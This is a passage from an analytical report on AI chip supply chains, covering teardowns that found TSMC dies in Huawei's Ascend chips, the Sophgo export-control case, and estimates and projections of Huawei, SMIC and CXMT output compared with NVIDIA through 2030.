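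In return, the United States agreed to lower its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. It also gave Taiwanese chipmakers an allowance for imports free of duties under Section 232, the national-security law behind the 25% duty on H200s bound for China. While a company is building an American factory, it may import chips equivalent to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying those duties. Once the factory is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times the new capacity. For a factory planned for 20,000 wafers a month, the allowance would be 50,000 wafers a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. The larger allowance during construction gives TSMC a reason to always be building another factory.

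The allowance matters little under the January duty, which already exempts most chips for American use, but it would matter if Trump imposed the broader chip tariff he has threatened. In February the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs, which removed the original legal basis for the general 15% rate. The ruling did not affect Section 232, so the threat of a chip tariff still gives Washington leverage over TSMC.

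### How fast production should move

Many Taiwanese fear that the United States will have less reason to defend the island once it can make advanced chips at home. In 2025, former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of handing TSMC to Trump as a protection fee. Others worry that suppliers and engineers will follow the factories abroad. President Lai Ching-te's government replies that research and the newest processes will stay in Taiwan. TSMC is building 13 plants there.

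Lutnick argues that relying on factories so close to China is too dangerous. In September 2025 he proposed that the United States make half the chips it needs, and said this would leave the country better able to help Taiwan in a crisis. He later spoke of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, rejected the first proposal and called the second impossible, because the island had built its supplier network over decades.

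The two sides disagree about whether American dependence makes Taiwan safer, but the dispute will have little practical effect before 2030. If the estimates above are roughly right, Arizona will still have less than a tenth of TSMC's capacity at 5 nm and newer when the second factory is fully running. Taiwan will keep most of whatever protection its factories provide, and losing them would still harm the United States.

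American officials who want to reduce that exposure sooner could concentrate on packaging. Amkor expects its whole Arizona campus to cost $7 billion, about a third of the price of one advanced chip factory. Until that campus or TSMC's own packaging plant opens, additional wafers from Phoenix will mostly lengthen the queue for packaging in Taiwan.

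## What teardowns found inside Chinese AI chips

TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020, but most of the AI chips Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025 probably contained processor dies that TSMC made in Taiwan. Huawei does not disclose who makes its chips, so the evidence comes from laboratories that bought the chips and took them apart. Their findings suggest that China's production figures for those years include chips with dies made in Taiwan.

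### How a laboratory identifies a die

A technician records the markings on the package and X-rays it, then removes the lid and memory to photograph the bare processor die. Memory is often easy to identify because its makers put part numbers on the silicon. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, traced the memory in one of Huawei's newest phones to a specific Samsung product.

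Foundries seldom put their names on a logic die, so a laboratory has to identify the manufacturing process from the chip's structure. It cuts very thin slices, images them with an electron microscope, measures the spacing of repeated features and compares the results with chips of known origin. Ahmad and Wagner, whose laboratory belongs to the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor with a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6, an improved version of its 7 nm process.

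| Measurement | Kirin 9030 (SMIC N+3) | Helio G99 (TSMC N6) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between transistor gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a row of basic circuits | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Spacing of the lowest wiring layer | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Spacing of the next wiring layer | 38 nm | about 57 nm |
| Transistors per mm² | 113 million | 108 million |

The gates are equally far apart in both chips, so that measurement alone could not tell SMIC from TSMC. The wiring could.

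In the slices, the narrow wires in SMIC's lowest layer vary between 21.5 and 24 nm in width. This variation is consistent with quadruple patterning, in which the factory turns each printed line into four. But a slice does not show the wavelength of light used to print it, and Ahmad and Wagner do not try to identify which layers of the TSMC chip needed EUV.

It is harder to tell when a die was made. A package often carries a code for the week of assembly, such as week 45 of 2025 on one memory package from a Kirin 9030 phone, but the die inside may be years older. Analysts who opened a laptop that Huawei launched in late 2023 found a 5 nm TSMC chip packaged in 2020, before Huawei lost access to TSMC. Some observers had thought the laptop's processor showed that SMIC had reached 5 nm.

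### TSMC dies and Korean memory in the Ascend 910 series

Die photographs without process measurements can mislead about who made a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* attributed the Ascend 910B to SMIC and described how much its die differed from that of the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made. But a new layout proves only that Huawei redesigned the chip, not who manufactured it. The Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a 910B in 2024 and found a TSMC die, according to BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*. SMIC also made 910B dies, so the earlier attribution may have been right for other units.

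TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C, which joins two such dies. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights found TSMC dies in multiple samples, along with HBM2E. HBM2E is a type of high-bandwidth memory three generations older than the HBM4 in NVIDIA's Rubin. It came from Samsung in one sample and SK Hynix in another, according to a fuller copy of Bloomberg's text in *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*.

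Other laboratories seem to have got the same result. The SemiAnalysis report *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) stated that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910B and 910C chips and that every one used TSMC dies.

The Korean memory does not by itself prove that either supplier broke the law. Until December 2024, both could sell HBM to most Chinese companies, though not to Huawei without a licence. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) alleges that Samsung's Chinese customers passed their purchases on to Huawei.

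### The Sophgo case

Sophgo is a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. It was an ordinary TSMC customer until TechInsights found a die in the 910B that matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo.

TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and reported the matter to the US Commerce Department in October 2024. The department was already looking into TSMC's possible work for Huawei, according to press reports. TSMC's public response did not name any customer (Lim, 2024, *TSMC says it will take ‘prompt action to ensure compliance’*).

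On 27 October, Sophgo denied ever having had a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove this. Nobody has publicly explained how the dies got from one company to the other, so they may have passed through a third company. The House Select Committee on China (2026) nevertheless calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei.

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips at 7 nm and below to Chinese customers, Reuters reported. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the Entity List, as Verdict notes, and issued the foundry due diligence rule in response to the case. The 910C's dies measure about 665 mm² each. At TSMC's 7 nm density of 91 million transistors per square millimetre, one die has

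665 × 91 million ≈ 61 billion transistors

which is twice the limit that the new rule set for a whole package, so a foundry applying the rule could have caught the order.

TSMC has not yet paid a penalty for the lapse, as far as is publicly known. In April 2025 Reuters reported that it could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the transactions, but Seagate's fine was about 27% of the value of the drives it had shipped to Huawei. In August 2026 the House committee still described the TSMC penalty as "potential", and BIS has announced no settlement since.

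### How many dies Huawei got

The most cited estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, which put the number at 2.9 million in April 2025 and at more than 2.9 million that September. Patel, Nishball and Xie say this is enough for 800,000 910Bs, with one processor die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, with two:

800,000 + 2 × 1,050,000 = 2,900,000

They attribute their production figures to the firm's own model of the data-centre industry but do not show how the model calculates the number of dies.

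Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's order, according to a Reuters report carried by the South China Morning Post. Sources cited by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the number at over 2 million, according to TrendForce. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote of "potentially millions" in a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

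Epoch AI estimates that the wafers were worth roughly $500 million but doesn't explain how it got that figure. SemiAnalysis had published the same figure in April 2025, and the House committee cites SemiAnalysis for it, so all three figures probably come from a single estimate. SemiAnalysis published it eight days after Reuters reported the possible $1 billion fine. The maximum fine is twice the value of the transactions, so the $500 million figure could have come from halving the fine.

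The two SemiAnalysis figures are at least compatible. If TSMC charged $10,000 for a 7 nm wafer (an assumed price), $500 million bought 50,000 wafers. A wafer holds about 80 dies of this size, and 2.9 million good dies would mean

2,900,000 ÷ 50,000 = 58 good dies per wafer

or a yield of 73%, which is reasonable for a process TSMC had run for years. However, 2 million dies would mean a yield of 50%, which is also possible for such a large die. The check makes 10 million dies implausible but cannot decide between two and three million.

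### What the dies did for China's output

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. The 2024 chips needed between 0.5 million and 0.76 million processor dies, depending on how many were 910Cs. The 2025 chips would need about 1.46 million if the other 152,000 were 910Bs, bringing the total for both years to between 2.0 million and 2.2 million.

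On these numbers, TSMC's 2.9 million dies could have supplied every Ascend chip Huawei shipped in two years, even if a quarter of the dies failed in packaging. Some of those chips used dies made by SMIC, though, and Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to last until about mid-2026. They think Huawei would have made far fewer chips without them.

Huawei's output grew by nearly 60% between 2024 and 2025 on these estimates, but it could have achieved that without any additional good dies from SMIC, by packaging more of the Taiwanese dies it already had. The increase is therefore better evidence of a lapse in export enforcement than of progress at SMIC. If the packaging took place in China, the increase does show that Chinese companies could package these chips in large numbers.

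### SMIC's progress in phone chips

The best physical evidence of what SMIC can do comes from Huawei's phones. SMIC was shipping its first 7 nm-class process, N+1, by 2022. In 2023 Huawei returned to making its own flagship phone processors with the Kirin 9000S, built on SMIC's N+2 process. The Kirin 9030 followed in late 2025, and observers disagreed about which process it used until TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) showed that it was N+3. Ahmad and Wagner reached the same conclusion in their own laboratory.

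Between N+2 and N+3, SMIC reduced both the distance between gates and the height of each row of circuits by about 9.5%. Together these changes fit

1 ÷ (0.905 × 0.905) ≈ 1.22

or 22% more circuits into the same area. That gives SMIC about the density of N6, which TSMC introduced in 2020 and which uses EUV. The resulting phone processor performs like Android flagships from three years earlier. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer arithmetic than Huawei's fastest core on less than a quarter of the power.

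A phone processor is a small die, and an AI chip is harder to make. In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips because yields on such large dies would be too low. Epoch AI believes Huawei is using N+3 for the Ascend 950 anyway. Its illustrative assumption of a 70% yield for a phone die of 137 mm² implies 12% for a die of 800 mm². At the same defect rate, the yield for a die of about 400 mm², the size of those in the 950, would be

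0.70^(400 ÷ 137) ≈ 35%

TechInsights may well be right about dies as large as NVIDIA's but too pessimistic about smaller ones like the 950's.

### The Ascend 950 and other Huawei parts

No public teardown of the Ascend 950 appears to exist, although it is the first generation that Epoch AI expects to depend mainly on SMIC. The closest available evidence is the purported photograph from which Epoch AI inferred the 950PR's memory. Identifying who made the processor dies would take more than a photograph of the package, but cross-sections could show it because the wiring of SMIC's N+3 process differs clearly from that of TSMC's 7 nm family.

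SemiAnalysis alleges that Huawei still gets other parts from TSMC, but this remains unproven. In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote that they believed shell companies were ordering Huawei's server processors and the switch chips that connect the processors in its large systems. They said one of the server processors, the Kunpeng 930, used TSMC's 5 nm process, which is more advanced than anything SMIC had in production. They published a picture of the chip but no process measurements with it.

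If this is true, it would help Huawei's AI business even without new Ascend dies from Taiwan, because SMIC could use the spare capacity for AI chips. TSMC cannot rule it out. The company concedes in its annual report that its place in the supply chain limits what it knows about how its chips are ultimately used, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China*.

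### What a few samples can establish

One chip is enough to prove that TSMC dies reached Huawei. It takes more to estimate how many of Huawei's chips contain them. Suppose half of all 910Cs did. The chance that five chips picked at random would all have TSMC dies is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

so even a handful of consistent results would suggest that most did. But laboratories do not pick at random. They buy what resellers offer, which may come from one or two batches, and nobody has published the total number of Ascend chips examined. Chips from late in a production run could also differ from early ones as Huawei's stocks ran down.

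Ahmad and Wagner opened several 16-gigabyte units of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max and found Samsung memory in some and memory from China's CXMT in others, so a teardown of a single phone would have identified only one supplier. The Samsung memory was of a type still in production, so it need not have come from an old stockpile, though the teardown could not establish how Huawei got it.

The same problem will arise with the Ascend 950DT. In Epoch AI's model, a quarter of the 950DTs made in 2026 use smuggled foreign memory, though Epoch calls this part of the model speculative. If so, a laboratory that opened five random units would have about a 24% chance of finding only Chinese memory.

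## Estimates of how many AI chips China can make

Huawei does not publish how many AI chips it makes, so analysts estimate the number from factory capacity, memory supplies and press reports. In the most detailed public estimate, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Together, those chips would have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips NVIDIA makes that year. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but SMIC's factories could also limit production if their capacity is at the low end of the estimates.

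### From wafers to H100-equivalents

An analyst calculates two ceilings. One is the number of chips for which SMIC can make processor dies:

wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

The other is the number for which Huawei can get memory:

HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip

Huawei can't make more chips than the lower ceiling, and some of those fail in packaging. Epoch AI assumes that 20% do.

To compare Huawei with NVIDIA, the analyst then converts the chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of NVIDIA's H100. The Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so a 950 counts as 0.51 of an H100.

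The older Ascend 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so Epoch AI uses 16-bit speeds for it. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), by Huawei's deputy chairman, puts the speed of a system of 384 910Cs at up to 300 quadrillion operations a second, or about 780 trillion per chip. The H100 performs 989 trillion at 16 bits, so a 910C counts as 0.79 of an H100, which is more than the new Huawei chip that replaces it.

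### Why the Ascend 950 has smaller dies

Epoch AI's illustrative yield of 70% for a phone die of 137 mm² implies a defect density of

−ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 cm² ≈ 0.26 defects per cm²

A standard wafer holds about 80 dies of 665 mm², the size in the 910C, or about 143 dies of 400 mm², the size in the 950. At that defect density, the number of good dies per wafer is

80 × e^(−0.26 × 6.65) ≈ 14 for the 910C

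143 × e^(−0.26 × 4.00) ≈ 50 for the 950

Both chips use two dies, so a wafer is enough for seven 910Cs or twenty-five 950s. Each wafer therefore provides about 5.5 H100-equivalents of computing power as 910Cs, or 12.7 as 950s. Huawei accepted a weaker chip and got more than twice the computing power from each wafer. The real gain is probably smaller, because the 950 uses SMIC's newer N+3 process, which is likely to have more defects at first. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also considers whether smaller dies, advanced packaging and more SMIC capacity could together offset the export controls.

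Press reports suggest how far off the assumed defect density might be. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield on its latest AI chips had reached nearly 40%. For a 665 mm² die, that implies about 0.14 defects per cm², at which a wafer would give 32 good dies of that size or 82 of the smaller one. But Huawei was using many dies from TSMC at the time, so the 40% may not describe SMIC alone. Bloomberg reported ten months later that Cambricon, another Chinese designer, was getting a yield of only about 20% from SMIC on its best chips. At Epoch AI's defect density, a die of about 620 mm², a plausible size for an AI chip, would have that yield.

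### SMIC's capacity and Huawei's own factories

Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year. They forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these numbers conservative. Tom's Hardware reports a goal of increasing 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of 20,000.

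Huawei's AI chips need fairly few of these wafers. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million chips of the 950 series. They contain 2.14 million dies, and Huawei would need about 2.7 million to allow for losses in packaging:

2.7 million ÷ 50 ÷ 12 ≈ 4,500 wafers a month

That is about 7% of the capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026. If SMIC's yield were half as high, the share would still be 15%.

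At the lowest capacity figure, 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC could just about supply Huawei's phones and new AI chips, but it would have little left for other customers or for additional 910C dies. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, and 40 million phone processors (an illustrative number) would take 10,000 wafers a month on top of those needed for AI chips.

Patel and colleagues thought SMIC had capacity to spare for AI partly because phone companies such as Xiaomi could have TSMC make their processors. The November 2026 US rule puts that arrangement at risk. Chinese designers who lose access to TSMC's newer processes will probably turn to SMIC, increasing demand for its capacity.

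Huawei is also building its own factories. Patel and colleagues put its spending on chipmaking equipment at $7.3 billion in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. They cite reports that factories linked to Huawei could together make more than SMIC in 2026. TrendForce relays a report that several Huawei-linked companies in southern China are preparing to make advanced chips. It also says that Hua Hong, a Chinese foundry known for older processes, is moving toward making them. Epoch AI's estimate does not depend on when these factories start, because it assumes memory runs out before dies do.

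### The HBM stockpile

Before the American controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024, Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks. According to Patel and colleagues, 11.4 million came directly from Samsung, which shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and the deadline for compliance. A 910C needs eight stacks:

13 million ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million chips

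That is the most 910Cs the stockpile could support if Huawei got all of it and every package worked. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80%, or 10.4 million stacks. By the end of 2025, it had made about 300,000 of the earlier 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. Including packaging losses, these took about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for

2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000 chips

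Epoch AI raises this estimate to 430,000 because it thinks some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory, leaving more of the stockpile for 2026.

The 13 million figure and Epoch AI's figures for memory factories both come from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 chips in 2025, and SemiAnalysis estimates 805,000. This close agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the two organisations share so many inputs.

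### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI assigns each type of chip to the memory that suits it. The last column multiplies the units by the conversion rates above.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, possibly from China's CXMT | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Korean HBM | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 120,000 |
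| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| **Total** | **1.5 million** | | **880,000** |

Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to make 5.9 million chips in the same year, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. NVIDIA would make about four times as many chips as Huawei, each with nearly seven times the computing power on average. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share of computing power would reach only 6%.

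Huawei does somewhat better on memory bandwidth. Multiplying Epoch AI's unit figures by each chip's bandwidth gives Huawei a little over 5% of NVIDIA's total. Both comparisons use theoretical speeds and leave out software, where NVIDIA is ahead.

The largest number in the table, 750,000 950PRs, is also one of the least certain. It comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, and Tom's Hardware wrote that full-scale shipments would begin only in the second half of the year. If Huawei makes 500,000 instead, its total falls to about 750,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI notes that the Wall Street Journal also reported a plan for 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. That report offers some support, but half of Epoch AI's total already comes from a reported plan, and Huawei may miss both plans.

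Huawei's public statements give a minimum for the number of 910C chips. The company said at its annual conference in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C (杨, 2026, *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*). At 384 chips each, these systems would contain about 384,000 chips, a little over a third of the 910Cs that Epoch AI counts through 2026. The rest may be in ordinary servers or not yet installed.

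Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a much lower figure, telling Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. By September Huawei had deployed more than 300 of its 910C systems, according to Xu, and these alone would have held about 115,000 chips. Kessler's figure now looks much too low, unless he was counting only chips with Chinese-made dies.

### Where the 2025 forecast was wrong

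Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei would make fewer AI chips in 2026 than in 2025. They expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and then depend on CXMT. They thought CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They wrote that Huawei would not reach even 1 million chips without more foreign HBM.

The 950PR accounts for most of the difference from Epoch AI's 1.5 million. Patel and colleagues had considered slower kinds of memory and dismissed them as unsuitable for leading language models or for serving many users. Huawei avoided this problem by using the slower memory only in the 950PR, a chip for processing prompts. Xu calls that memory a low-cost form of HBM, while Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the kind used in phones. Either way, Huawei can make hundreds of thousands of these chips without using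 its scarce conventional HBM.

The stockpile also lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected. Their forecast for chips with Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's 240,000, but the chips in Epoch AI's forecast need less memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use a version of the 950DT with 96 gigabytes, compared with 128 in a 910C. Huawei would then get about 23 million gigabytes of working Chinese HBM in 2026, instead of the 32 million to 38 million in the earlier forecast. Part of the gap is because Epoch AI assumes that other designers will get a quarter of CXMT's HBM.

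### CXMT's late start

Even Epoch AI's lower number may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026.

Epoch AI had allowed for CXMT's HBM production to grow slowly at first. SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM in late 2025, and forecast 30,000 for 2026, 55,000 for 2027 and 100,000 for 2028. Epoch AI treats these as year-end levels and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Chips finished in 2026 therefore use wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026, when it was using far fewer than 30,000 a month. These two adjustments cut the estimate for 2026 by a factor of four.

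CXMT still seems to have fallen behind schedule on HBM3, which is two generations older than the HBM4 in NVIDIA's Rubin. It planned to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but had placed no orders for mass production when Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* appeared. Tom's Hardware has also reported a later target, the end of 2026. The smaller XMC has bought equipment for about 3,000 wafers a month, which fits Epoch AI's assumption that it makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT.

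CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly. HBM3 dies are three or four times as large as ordinary memory dies, so each wafer holds far fewer. In a record year for Chinese memory makers, CXMT gives up a lot of profitable sales for every wafer it switches to HBM3. SemiAnalysis reported in June 2026 that CXMT was about to list its shares in Shanghai, which may soon let outsiders see more of this.

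If CXMT and XMC supplied no HBM for chips finished in 2026, Huawei would make 1.26 million chips instead of 1.5 million. Its computing power would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of NVIDIA's. The 2026 estimate therefore depends little on CXMT, but the projections for later years depend on it heavily.

Huawei got HBM for the 950DTs it delivered in November, but Downing notes that it has not named the source. The company is also designing its own HBM, with a connection to the processor twice as wide as HBM4's. According to Faisal (2026), in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*, it will present the design at a conference in February 2027, though a conference paper is not evidence of volume production. The design bonds five layers of silicon as whole wafers, so one bad die can ruin a stack. If 90% of the dies in each layer worked (an illustrative number), only 59%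 of the stacks would work.

### Smuggled memory and rising prices

Epoch AI estimates how much HBM is smuggled by treating unusual revenue increases at two distributors of Samsung memory as illegal HBM sales and dividing those increases by a price of $15 a gigabyte.

Prices have since risen far above that. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that a unit of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, cost several hundred dollars in late 2025 and about $4,000 a year later (Stan 2026, *HBM smuggling*). A stack of HBM3E usually holds 24 or 36 gigabytes, so the later price is roughly $110 to $170 a gigabyte. If the distributors' prices rose similarly, their extra revenue in late 2026 represents far less memory than Epoch AI assumes.

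Huawei nevertheless seems to expect to get a lot of foreign memory. Stan writes that it has told some customers that its next chip, the 960DT, will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The chip's specifications fit that account. It will have 288 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Eight of the larger Korean HBM3E stacks would provide almost exactly that.

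Rising chip prices also suggest a memory shortage. By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000. At that price, NVIDIA's B300 offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. At $37,000, the B300 offers more than six times as much arithmetic per dollar and about twice as much memory bandwidth per dollar.

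Huawei does not seem short of customers at these prices. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted in September that it could not keep up with demand.

### Cambricon and the other designers

Cambricon, based in Beijing, had revenue of 4.6 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, several times that of most other Chinese AI chip start-ups, according to TrendForce. Cambricon does not report how many cards it sells. At an assumed 60,000 yuan a card, its revenue would equal sales of about 77,000 cards, an annual rate of roughly 100,000.

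Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon wanted to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its two most advanced models, the 590 and the 690. It will probably miss that target. TrendForce warned that mass production of the 690 might slip to the second half of 2026 and that SMIC was short of capacity. In September, Reuters' sources still described the 690 as an upcoming product, though Cambricon had already raised the chip's indicated price by 20% to 30%. MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, two smaller designers, made similar increases.

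Memory is a problem for these companies too. If Huawei took 80% of the HBM stockpile, about 2.6 million stacks were left for Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba, Biren and others. At an illustrative six stacks per chip, that is enough for about 430,000 chips over two years.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI computing power. If so, the total for all Chinese designers in 2026 is about

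880,000 ÷ 0.8 = 1.1 million H100-equivalents

which is still less than 5% of NVIDIA's output. A comparison of the two countries' designers would be more lopsided, since Google, Amazon and AMD also have large numbers of chips made.

### Projections to 2028 and 2030

At its 2026 conference, Huawei moved the 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. These are the specifications of its recent and planned chips, with two from NVIDIA for comparison:

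| Chip | Date | 4-bit operations (quadrillion a second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | Not supported | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 8 | Not announced | 14.4 TB/s |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2025 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
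| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 35 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |

Rubin performs 17.5 times as many operations a second as the 950 and will still be nearly nine times as fast as the 960DT. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind NVIDIA's until at least 2030.

Releasing the 960DT earlier may not increase Huawei's total computing power much while memory is in short supply. The chip has twice the arithmetic speed of the 950DT, but also twice the memory of the 950DT's 144-gigabyte version. Huawei would therefore get the same computing power per gigabyte as it gets from that version, and less than it gets from the 96-gigabyte version.

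Epoch AI's longer projections mostly count only chips with Chinese HBM:

| Year | Memory supply | Huawei's H100-equivalents | Compared with NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Chinese HBM only | About 120,000 | 0.5% |
| 2028 | Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028 | The same, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030 | Very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of NVIDIA's output in 2028 |

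Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, NVIDIA's lead over a Huawei limited to Chinese HBM stays above 20-fold through 2028.

However, the reasons for this gap change between 2026 and 2028. In 2026, NVIDIA has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, its advantage in HBM falls to 11 times, while its advantage per gigabyte rises to nine times. Huawei would then gain more from a better chip than it does now, and comparatively less from more memory.

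Epoch AI includes the massive-smuggling case to show that even an implausible supply would not close the gap. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, and roughly $300 billion or more at the prices quoted in Shenzhen in November 2026.

The 2030 case is also generous. It assumes that Chinese companies can process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, about 18 times their HBM capacity at the end of 2026. Epoch AI cites estimates of 1.4 million wafers a month for the whole country. The last comparison also uses NVIDIA's 2028 output, so Huawei's share of 2030 production would be smaller if NVIDIA keeps growing.

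But the "Chinese HBM only" rows understate what a purely Chinese supply chain could make, because they leave out the 950PR. If CXMT makes the 950PR's memory and SMIC makes its dies, all 750,000 of these chips could come from China. Adding them to the 240,000 950DTs gives 990,000 chips, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, or 2.2% of NVIDIA's output in 2026. Huawei may keep making chips of this kind, since it plans a 960PR for the third quarter of 2027. Its output in 2027 and 2028 could then exceed the table's estimates, though the extra chips would mainly suit work that needs little memory bandwidth.

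### LogicFolding

SMIC cannot print much smaller transistors, so Huawei wants to stack dies instead. Its LogicFolding method splits a circuit between two dies, one on top of the other. Tiny copper pads on the dies join directly, without solder, which leaves room for enough connections to make the pair work as a single chip.

Stacking puts up to twice as many transistors on the same footprint. It can also make the chip faster, because a signal that had to cross the die can instead travel a short distance to the other layer. Huawei hopes to stack memory on logic later, which could let the memory connect across the whole face of the die. Data normally enters a die along its edges, and doubling a die's width quadruples its area but only doubles its perimeter, leaving less edge per unit of area.

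Huawei first used LogicFolding in a 2026 phone processor. It reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre, and either a 13% higher clock speed or, at a reduced clock speed and voltage, 41% less power. Huawei also seems to count transistors differently from independent laboratories. It gives 155 million per square millimetre for its 2025 phone processor, the Kirin 9030, but the SemiAnalysis laboratory found 113 million. Huawei's target of 400 million in 2031 is therefore hard to compare with TSMC's figures.

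An AI chip is much harder to fold. If a factory bonds two untested dies, both must work:

137 mm²: 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 49% of stacks

400 mm²: 0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 12% of stacks

800 mm²: 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 1% of stacks

Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones, but it would still need two good dies where it now needs one. Stacking also makes heat harder to remove, because the heat from one layer has to escape through the other. An AI chip uses hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor.

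LogicFolding suits Huawei's circumstances. If SMIC has wafers to spare and HBM remains scarce, folding would let Huawei put more computing power beside each stack of memory. The export controls also do not cover most of the bonding tools. But Huawei does not plan a folded Ascend until 2030, while Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to stack dies in its Feynman chips in 2028, using a TSMC process with transistors about twice as dense. Epoch AI estimates that this would give Feynman nearly four times the transistor density of the Ascend chips on sale at that time.

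### Higher estimates

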